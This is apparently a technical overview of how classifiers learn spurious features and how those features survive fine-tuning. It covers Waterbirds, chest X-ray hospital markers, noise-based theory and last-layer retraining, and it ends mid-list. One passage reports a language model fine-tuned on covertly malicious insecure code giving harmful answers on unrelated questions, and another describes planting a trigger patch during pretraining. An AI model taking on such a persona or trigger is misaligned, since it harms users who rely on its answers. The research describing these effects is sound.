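# Spurious correlations in fine-tuned models: the theory of how they are learned and passed on

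## What a spurious feature is, and what fine-tuning does

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. A training procedure fits the classifier's rule to examples with known labels, and the rule can use any property of the inputs, or feature, that helps to predict those labels. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where people later use the classifier. Its correlation with the label is a spurious correlation. Many models now go through two rounds of training, a long one on general data and a shorter one, called fine-tuning, on a specific task, and they can learn a spurious feature in either round. Researchers have developed theory to try to explain when a classifier learns such a feature and when the feature survives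 fine-tuning.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard example of a spurious feature is the background in pictures of cows and camels. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, added camels in a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a very low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

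*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) puts the share at 95 percent for both animals. With 1,000 pictures of each, the training data fall into four groups:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 950 (majority) | 50 (minority) |
| Camel | 50 (minority) | 950 (majority) |

The background agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees with it in the minority groups. A classifier that uses only the background gets 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures right, an average accuracy of 95 percent. But it scores 100 percent on both majority groups and 0 percent on both minority groups, so its accuracy on its worst group, called worst-group accuracy, is zero. Its average accuracy falls to 50 percent on a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, and to 5 percent if the majority and minority proportions are reversed.

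By comparison, a classifier that uses only the animal's shape and is right nine times in ten on any background has average and worst-group accuracies of 90 percent. Anyone who chooses between the two by average accuracy on new photographs from the same source will choose the background rule.

Trained networks can rely almost entirely on a spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports models with about 50 percent accuracy averaged over the groups and almost 0 percent in the worst group. Reliance was nearly total when the spurious feature was simple, such as the brightness of the background.

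Waterbirds, the usual benchmark, is a milder case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with 95 percent of each kind of bird on the matching background. Its 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes but assigns them to the wrong birds.) Standard training, which minimises the average error over the training examples, gave 97.3 percent average test accuracy and 60.0 percent in the worst group, so the network relied partly on the background.

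It also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds that were exceptions. A network with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly is over-parameterised. Such a network can memorise a few exceptions individually, so high accuracy on the training set doesn't show whether it relies on a spurious feature. Many settings of its parameters fit the data equally well, and the training procedure's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias.

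*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) points out that "majority" and "minority" refer to counts in the training data, while "worst" refers to test accuracy. The worst group is usually a minority group, but not always.

### Stability as the dividing line

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we should not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They imagine photographs from two countries, with cows on pasture 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. The link between grass and the label "cow" varies between the countries, but the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. A spurious feature can still be strongly correlated with the label, as grass is here, where it predicts "cow" better than a mediocre shape detector does.

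A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label wherever people use the model. Papers also call it an invariant, causal or signal feature. The training distribution is the source of the training examples. A shifted distribution is a different source, in which the spurious correlation is weaker or reversed.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this with two labels per example, a class label y (cow or camel) and a bias label b (grass or sand). The core features depend only on y and the spurious ones only on b. Cows and grass look the same in both distributions, but how often y and b occur together changes. In the table above, P(cow, grass) is 0.475, while P(cow) × P(grass) is 0.25, so the two labels are dependent. In the test distribution they are independent.

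In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a least-squares regression relies mostly on an unstable predictor. Let X₁ be a random quantity with variance σ². Let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. One dataset has σ² = 10 and another has σ² = 20. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both datasets. Predicting it from X₂ alone gives about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, so X₂ is the unstable predictor. When σ² = 10, a regression on both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and only 0.09 on X₁, because X₂ tracks Y more closely. If a later process fixes X₂ at a million, that regression's prediction will be wrong by roughly 900,000.

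Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to mean a correlation with no causal link between the variables. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the moon and neither affects the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. Yet it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from night light might do fairly well. A causal link can also be unreliable for prediction. In the regression above, Y causes X₂, but the link between them is the one that fails. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious" without referring to causation. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, 126 framed spuriousness as a failure to generalise and 12 framed it causally, with some papers counted under several headings.

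Chance correlation in a small sample is a separate problem. Suppose we have ten photographs and a thousand yes-or-no features set by coin flips. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so we expect about one perfect match. That match won't hold up in more photographs from the same source, but the grass would still agree with the label 95 percent of the time in two million pictures. An ordinary held-out test set also comes from the same source, so it catches chance correlations but misses spurious features.

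A merely irrelevant feature, such as whether the photographer stood to the left or right of the animal, predicts the label in neither distribution, so training gains nothing from using it. Papers often blur the distinction between spurious and irrelevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, describe spurious correlations as predictive in the training data but irrelevant to the true labelling function. That description fits the cows well enough, but Bell and Wang object that relevance depends on what the researcher takes the task to be. In one ImageNet picture labelled "tench" (a fish), a person poses with a catch, and the person counts as irrelevant because the benchmark has no label for anglers.

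A definition based on stability avoids that judgement but requires another, because someone has to name the distributions across which the link should hold. Bell and Wang find that papers rarely name them. No correlation survives every conceivable change of distribution, so requiring features to generalise everywhere would make all of them spurious.

### A hospital marker that does predict disease

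In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent were. Technicians at different hospitals place a metal token in the corner of the image in different ways. A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from used the token, among many other cues, and was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two sites.

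Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one.) The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figure is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of its confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) is below 0.931.

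The token does not cause pneumonia, but it carries real information about who is sick as long as the two hospitals go on seeing the same kinds of patients. By the stability definition, it is not spurious for a model that will only serve those patients, but it is spurious for a model that will be used in Indiana. Zech and colleagues could change the gap between internal and Indiana performance by changing how they sampled patients. When they sampled so that both hospitals had 5 percent pneumonia, AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9 percent for Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent for NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

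The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and among patients with portable scans, 41.1 percent of inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8 percent of emergency patients. A network told the two departments' scans apart without error. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes a possible extreme case, in which a machine serves only a COVID-19 ward and a network could infer the diagnosis from the machine's signature in the image.

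Chest tubes are a harder case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so a tube on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung, plausibly at every hospital. Judged across hospitals, the tube therefore looks like a core feature. But a patient with a collapsed lung who has just arrived in the emergency department has no tube yet, and a classifier that relies on the tube would miss the condition. If the shifted distribution consists of untreated patients, the tube is spurious. The definition gives the right answer here only if someone who knows what the classifier is for chooses the distribution.

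### Linear classifiers, representations and fine-tuning

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and takes the label from the sign of the sum. Let a core feature c and a spurious feature s each be +1 for cow and −1 for camel, with positive weights w_c and w_s. In the majority groups, s = c and the classifier is always right. In the minority groups, s = −c, so the sum becomes (w_c − w_s)c and the classifier is right only if w_c is larger than w_s. Real features also have feature noise, which is variation the label does not explain, so accuracy changes gradually with the weights instead of changing abruptly when w_s overtakes w_c.

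Gradient descent is the usual way to find the weights. It computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) give the gradient of the logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes. For an input x with label y equal to 0 or 1, the gradient is (σ(w·x) − y)x, where w is the vector of weights and σ turns the score w·x into a probability. This is the prediction error times the input, so each example can move the weights only along its own direction. The weight on a feature orthogonal to the input, meaning that their inner product is zero, does not change.

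A neural network computes its own features, layer by layer. Its representation is the set of features computed before the last layer, which is a linear classifier on those features. A core feature can therefore be present in the representation while the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds. It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may account for part of that ability. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

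That earlier round of training, on a first and usually large dataset, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights and continues training on a new task, often with far fewer examples. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Last-layer retraining freezes the representation and fits only a new final linear layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) calls this linear probing, and Salman and colleagues call it fixed-feature transfer. An inherited feature is one that the model relied on before fine-tuning and still relies on afterwards.

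### Three ways in

A spurious feature can reach a fine-tuned model through the pretraining data, through the fine-tuning data, or through labels that another model produced.

Salman and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can inherit a reliance on spurious features from pretraining. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained networks on the altered set, and fine-tuned them for other tasks on images without the square. Adding the square to a test image still made the fine-tuned networks misclassify pictures they otherwise got right. Inspecting only the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the problem. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them.

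Fine-tuning data can also introduce the correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world, such as waterbirds being near water, from those that arise in collecting a dataset, such as a signature that happens to appear on the pictures of one class. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language-model case of the second kind. Earlier researchers had built a dataset of insecure code by prompting a model to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every example both teaches the task of writing insecure code and carries the malicious persona. The minority cells of the four-group table are therefore empty, and the data give the model no way to separate the task from the persona. Models fine-tuned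 on this dataset gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but models fine-tuned on a version that presented the insecure code as teaching material did not.

A less obvious source of spurious correlations is labels from another model. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a strong pretrained "student" that learns from the labels of a weaker "teacher". Imbalance can enter through the labelled examples that trained the teacher and through the unlabelled examples that the teacher then labels for the student. An extreme case shows why balancing only the student's examples may not help. Suppose a teacher that uses only the background labels 2,000 photographs, 500 in each of the four cells. It will label all 1,000 grass pictures "cow", camels included, and all 1,000 sand pictures "camel". The background then matches the label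 in all 2,000 photographs, while the animal's shape matches it in only 1,000, the rate expected by chance. Liu and colleagues assume a far less crude teacher, whose representation is rich enough to solve the task and whose errors come from having learned on limited, noisy data.

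## How noise decides which feature a classifier relies on

Even the most accurate classifier for the training distribution can rely on a spurious feature. When the core feature is noisy, a spurious feature that agrees with the label supplies information the core feature lacks, so that classifier uses both. The noise in each feature determines how much weight it gets.

### The best classifier for the training data

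Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c has a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ_c², the spurious feature s has one with mean y and variance σ_s², and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. To classify an input, we can compare how likely its features are under each label. For the core feature, the logarithm of that ratio is

((c + 1)² − (c − 1)²) / 2σ_c² = 2c/σ_c²

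and for the spurious feature it is 2s/σ_s². Independent noise lets us add the two, and the best classifier predicts +1 when the sum is positive. Its weights are therefore proportional to 1/σ_c² and 1/σ_s².

Take σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 0.5, which gives weights of 1 and 4. When y = +1, the score c + 4s has mean 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so it is positive with probability 0.987. Now suppose the spurious feature reverses, so that its mean is −y. The mean score drops to 1 − 4 = −3 and accuracy drops to 0.090. Swapping the two noise levels leaves training accuracy the same but changes the result of the reversal completely:

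| σ_c | σ_s | Weights (core, spurious) | Training accuracy | Accuracy after reversal | Accuracy from the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 4 | 0.987 | 0.090 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4, 1 | 0.987 | 0.910 | 0.977 |

In the top row, ignoring the spurious feature would cost almost 15 points of training accuracy. In the bottom row it would cost one.

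*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a version of this model with many features of each kind. It distinguishes the best classifier for the training data from the "optimal invariant predictor", which makes the best use of the core features and ignores the rest. Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to find the optimal invariant predictor by comparing several training distributions. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in the linear case the method succeeds if there are more training distributions than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, the resulting classifier still relies on spurious features.

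Which feature a classifier relies on depends on each feature's noise relative to its signal. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) fixes both variances at 1 and varies the distance between the class means instead of the noise. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation turns one version of the model into the other.

The example so far has no minority groups, because s centres on the label for every training example. Suppose instead that the background has no noise but disagrees with the label in 5 percent of examples, as in the cow and camel pictures. The background then always contributes log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in favour of its usual label, while the core feature still contributes 2c/σ_c². With σ_c = 1, the core feature outweighs a misleading background in only 32 percent of minority examples, so the best classifier's worst-group accuracy is 0.32. With σ_c =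 0.5, that accuracy rises to 0.90, although the share of exceptions is still 5 percent. Noise in the core feature is therefore a reason to use a spurious one, and analyses that assume very little feature noise leave it out.

### Feature noise, label noise and noise a network can memorise

The σ's above measure feature noise, such as one cow looking less like a typical cow than another, or one pasture being browner. Papers also use "noise" for two other things, which have different effects.

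Label noise means that some recorded labels are wrong. If a fixed share of labels (below one half) is flipped at random, the best classifier doesn't change, because an input that is more likely to be a cow is still more likely to be labeled "cow". Reliance shifts when the errors weaken one feature's link to the label more than the other's. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests both situations, flipping labels uniformly in one set of experiments and up to 60 percent of the labels in minority groups in another. At 60 percent, 30 of the 50 cows on sand would be labeled "camel", so most of them would support the background rule.

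Wrong labels also occur outside artificial tests. Waterbirds contains some, and Colored MNIST, a benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, has 25 percent label noise by design. A classifier that reads every digit correctly can match only 75 percent of the recorded labels, so colour is the better predictor if it matches more than that.

The remaining kind of noise carries no information about the label but lets a network recognise individual examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave each example a core feature, a spurious feature and N features of pure noise. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. A classifier can then correct its answer on one example by putting weight along that example's noise vector, with almost no effect on its answers to the others.

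Memorising examples makes a classifier's weights larger, and gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights among those that fit the data with a given margin. A classifier that uses a clean spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, so the squared size of its weights grows with their number, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all the examples. If minority examples are rare enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has smaller weights. In a related simulation with 3,000 examples, 10 percent of them in minority groups, the core features had a noise variance of 100 and the spurious ones a variance of 1. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while large models levelled off at around 55 percent, even though the training loss gave every group equal total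 weight. Large models did worse than small ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones.

Trained networks show signs of the same behaviour. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, interfering with particular neurons sharply reduced accuracy on minority groups but barely changed it on majority groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to find the memorised examples by distorting every training image in the same way and checking which ones the trained network then labels differently. Using the results to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when using the true group labels.

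Feature noise still matters when a training method removes some of the network's bias towards the spurious feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied the same three-part model after rescaling the data so that every direction had equal variance. When the two features have equal scale and equal noise σ², and the background and label have correlation ρ, their limiting formulas give a ratio of spurious weight to core weight of ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²). If one example in ten is an exception, ρ is 0.8, and the ratio is about 0.02 for σ = 0.1 and 0.59 for σ = 1.

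### Last-layer retraining

If a network has learned a good core feature but gives it too little weight, fixing this could take little data and training. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains its last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The smallest of the four Waterbirds validation groups has 133 images, so a balanced set has only 532. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights.

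They tested it on Waterbirds and three other datasets. CelebA asks for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, with words such as "never" as the spurious feature. CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious feature. The comparison method, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, and needs group labels for the whole training set. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

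| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in the weights on the features, not in the features themselves. Results on the Dominoes images also supported this. Each image joins a simple digit, the spurious feature, to a harder picture, the core feature. Some networks scored 0 percent in the worst group, yet a new linear layer could decode the core feature from their representations with high accuracy. The new layer failed when the digit matched the label in every training image and the core picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

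Retraining the last layer also only partly corrected a network's preference for texture over shape. A network trained on ImageNet classified by shape in 21.4 percent of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0 percent, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4 percent.

The benefit of last-layer retraining comes mostly from the balance of the new data. A last layer fitted to data with the old imbalance should give the spurious feature its old weight, since the best weights for those data have not changed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the initial training data and the retraining data. Retraining generally beat standard training only when the retraining data were better balanced than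 the initial data.

### When the learned features are already a mixture

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked when ordinary training produces features good enough for this remedy. In their model, labels depend on core features and spurious features depend on labels:

- The label is y = x₁β + ε_core, where x₁ holds the core features, β is a fixed direction of length 1, and the noise ε_core has variance η_core².
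- In training, the spurious features are x₂ = yγ + ε_spu, where γ is another direction of length 1 and each component of the noise has variance η_spu².
- In the shifted distribution, x₂ is just ε_spu, so it carries no information about the label.

They therefore use "core noise" to mean error in the label relative to the core features. The spurious features follow the label, including its errors. They note that their proofs also work if both kinds of feature depend on the label.

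The network has two linear layers and computes xWb, where W turns the input into a small number of learned features and b is the last layer. Ye and colleagues assume unlimited data, squared error, infinitely small gradient steps, and a core signal that lies in directions whose variance exceeds both noise levels. Training error is lowest when a share α = η_spu²/(η_core² + η_spu²) of the weight is on β and the rest is on γ. These are the same inverse-variance weights as in the Gaussian example. For the regression from Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise variances are 10 and 1, the formula gives the weights found earlier, 0.09 and 0.91.

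The mixing occurs in the learned features as well as in the last layer. At any moment, the gradient pushes every column of W along a single input direction, in proportion to that column's weight in b. That direction depends on which features still correlate with the network's errors, and both core and spurious features do. If the representation has only one learned feature, that feature ends up as α parts core to 1 − α parts spurious, and retraining the last layer can only rescale it. Scaling it up until the core part has the right size multiplies the spurious noise by η_core²/η_spu².

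The noise levels can strongly affect the error after retraining in the shifted distribution. Suppose the core signal has variance 4. With η_core = 1 and η_spu = 0.5, retraining reaches a mean squared error of 3, compared with a lowest possible error of 1 and an error of 5 for a constant prediction. With the noise levels swapped, retraining reaches 0.31, close to the lowest possible error of 0.25.

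Ye and colleagues proved a general version. When core noise is lower than spurious noise, the error after retraining is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible, a multiplier that is always less than 2, plus a term that vanishes as training continues. When core noise is higher, the error is at least 1 + c·η_core²/(2η_spu²) times the lowest possible, where c is between 0 and 1 and depends on the learned weights, so the error can grow with the ratio of core to spurious noise.

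The proof contains an exact expression for the error, which changes smoothly with the noise levels, even where they are equal. In the example above, setting both noise levels to 1 gives an error 1.8 times the lowest possible.

The lower bound also assumes that no combination of the learned features responds to the spurious input alone. If one did, the new last layer could subtract it from the mixture and recover a clean core feature.

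### Tests with flipped labels

Ye and colleagues tested the theory by flipping labels. For Dominoes, they separately flipped up to 20 percent of the car and truck photographs' labels and up to 20 percent of the digits' labels, then joined photographs and digits whose labels matched after flipping. They then compared retraining on the trained network's features with retraining on the ImageNet features it started from. Training the network improved accuracy by 6.7 points when core noise was below spurious noise. As core noise rose or spurious noise fell, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points.

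The Waterbirds experiment started with the original labels, which were treated as free of core noise. Core noise was then added by flipping equal numbers of labels in the majority and minority groups, so the bird matched fewer labels while the background still matched 95 percent. With no flips, training improved worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.81 points. With 10 percent core noise, training lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points. The effect was already negative at 6 percent core noise, just above the spurious noise of 5 percent.

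The label-flipping procedure offers a simpler explanation for that crossing point. Minority images, in which bird and background conflict, make up 5 percent of the data but receive half of the flips, and each of those flips gives the image the label that matches its background. At 5 percent core noise, half of the minority images therefore carry the background's label. At 10 percent all of them do, so the training set has no correctly labelled bird on the wrong background. With label noise this concentrated in the minority groups, almost any learner would rely more on the background.

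On CelebA, training did not show the same switch from helping to hurting. With 6 percent spurious noise, it helped by 2.5 points when there was no core noise and still helped by 0.5 points when core noise was 10 percent.

### Freeze then Train

Ye and colleagues propose keeping some features that the labels cannot distort. Their method, Freeze then Train, starts from a pretrained network and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels. It freezes those features, trains a second copy of the network normally to learn the others, then retrains the last layer on data from the shifted distribution.

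In the linear model, the frozen features mix core and spurious directions in a different proportion from the trained features. The last layer can therefore combine the two sets so that the spurious parts cancel. Ye and colleagues proved that, with enough frozen features, the error approaches the lowest possible for almost any pair of noise levels.

The table gives their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent, with the last layer retrained in every case. They grouped the images by background alone because the labels were unreliable, so the figures are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

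| Core noise | Standard training | Freeze then Train (a quarter frozen) | Frozen features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| 2% | 93.6 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| 8% | 88.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Mean | 91.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

With 6 percent noise or more, frozen ImageNet features alone did as well as the full Freeze then Train method, so most of the benefit on this dataset came from not overwriting the pretrained features. Training on the labels mattered more on CelebA, where frozen features alone averaged 92.2 percent, standard training 94.2 and Freeze then Train 94.5. On Dominoes, Freeze then Train averaged 78.1 percent, 4.1 points above standard training. It also beat the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.1 points on three image benchmarks with no added noise, where the shift was mostly in style, such as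 from photographs to sketches.

Two robust training methods, Just Train Twice and CVaR-DRO, did badly on the noisy Waterbirds labels, scoring 78.6 and 77.8 percent at 10 percent core noise. Both give extra weight to examples that the network gets wrong, and with label noise many of those are mislabelled. Freeze then Train is also limited because it needs a starting network that already represents the core feature. With random starting weights, principal component analysis has nothing useful to preserve.

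### Mixing without noise

Features can also mix for reasons unrelated to noise. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) replaced either the core half or the spurious half of Dominoes images with that of another image. The core half accounted for 95.6 percent of the total change in output for a network trained without a spurious correlation, and 69.9 percent for one trained with it. Last-layer retraining raised the second figure only to 81.6 percent.

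They traced the problem to a standard step in image networks that averages each feature over all positions. Before that step, a single position often responded to only one half of the image, and averaging mixed the responses to the two halves. When they replaced the plain average with learned weights on positions and retrained those weights along with the last layer, the core share rose to 95.2 percent. The change did not help on Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

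Information about the core feature can also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a two-layer network learned the core and spurious features in separate sets of neurons, although the easier spurious feature delayed learning of the core one. Last-layer retraining works well in such a network because it can reduce the weight on the spurious neurons without changing the weight on the core ones.

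## Why classifiers use a spurious feature they do not need

A spurious feature is useful when the core feature is noisy, but some core features are not noisy. If a cow's shape always identifies it, a classifier can ignore the background and still be as accurate as possible on the training distribution. Trained classifiers often use the background anyway. Explanations for this concern which classifier a training procedure reaches when several fit the data perfectly.

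Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks to isolate the problem. In these tasks:

- The core features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
- Once the label is known, the spurious feature carries no information about the core features.
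- The spurious feature has its own coordinate, orthogonal to the core features.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. For example, if there were many weakly predictive spurious features instead of one, their sum could match the label on every training example, and the classifier would use that sum.

The simplest such task has one core feature c and one spurious feature s, each +1 or −1, so there are four possible inputs. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin (its score multiplied by its label) of at least 1. A cow on grass requires w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and a cow on sand requires w_c − w_s ≥ 1. Any non-zero w_s pushes w_c above 1, so the smallest weights are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. This holds whether 5 percent of the cows are on sand or 50 percent, so the four-group table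 alone cannot explain the failure.

### The hardest examples are mostly in the majority

Real cows vary, and some are harder to recognise than others. If 95 percent of the pictures belong to majority groups, the hardest picture belongs to one of them with probability 0.95. Suppose the core feature is only 0.2 for the hardest majority cow but 1 for the hardest minority cow, with camels as mirror images. The constraints become

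0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

A classifier that uses only shape needs w_c = 5. The maximum-margin classifier has much smaller weights, w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67. It labels every training picture correctly, but it will misclassify any cow on sand whose core feature is below 0.4, while the shape-only classifier would get those cows right.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They measure it by comparing the smallest weights that fit the minority examples with the smallest that fit all the examples, using only core features in both cases. If r is the size of the first set of weights divided by the size of the second, and the spurious feature is ±1, their simplified theorem puts the spurious weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example r is 0.2, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. These bounds are loose, and Nagarajan and colleagues meant them only to show how the skew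 affects the spurious weight.

The explanation depends on larger datasets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for handwritten digits and small photographs but did not prove why it happens. They suspect the reason is that larger samples contain more rare, hard examples. They also trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an added two-valued "background colour". Accuracy on test data with the colours reversed fell steadily as the colour's agreement with the label in training rose from 50 to 100 percent.

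### Training that stops too soon

Even on the four-point task, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, gradient descent relies on it for a very long time. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for the exponential loss, which is e raised to minus the margin. If the weights start at zero, the steps are infinitely small and the background agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, then after training time t

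w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.95 this gives:

| Training time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47, and never shrinks. Its relative influence falls only because the core weight keeps growing, and this growth is logarithmic in training time because the gradients shrink along with the loss. Reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight to 0.05 would take a training time of about 14 trillion. If the background agreed with the label only half the time, the spurious weight would stay at zero.

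Every classifier in the table gets all four kinds of picture right because its core weight is larger than its spurious weight. Harder test pictures can cause errors. For example, the classifier at t = 10 misclassifies a half-hidden cow on sand with a core feature of 0.5, but the classifier at t = 100 gets it right.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this statistical skew separately from the geometric one. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifier has the maximum margin, yet neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature. For linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks, they also proved upper bounds on reliance on the spurious feature,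 and these bounds are zero when neither skew is present.

### Memorising the minority

The memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues also compares the sizes of weights. They proved that in their model the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, given enough noise features and these conditions:

- There are at least 100 minority examples, and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them.
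- The core feature has a variance of at least 1 around its class mean of ±1.
- The spurious feature has a variance of at most 1/(16 ln(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples.
- The noise vectors have an expected squared length of at most n_maj/360,000.

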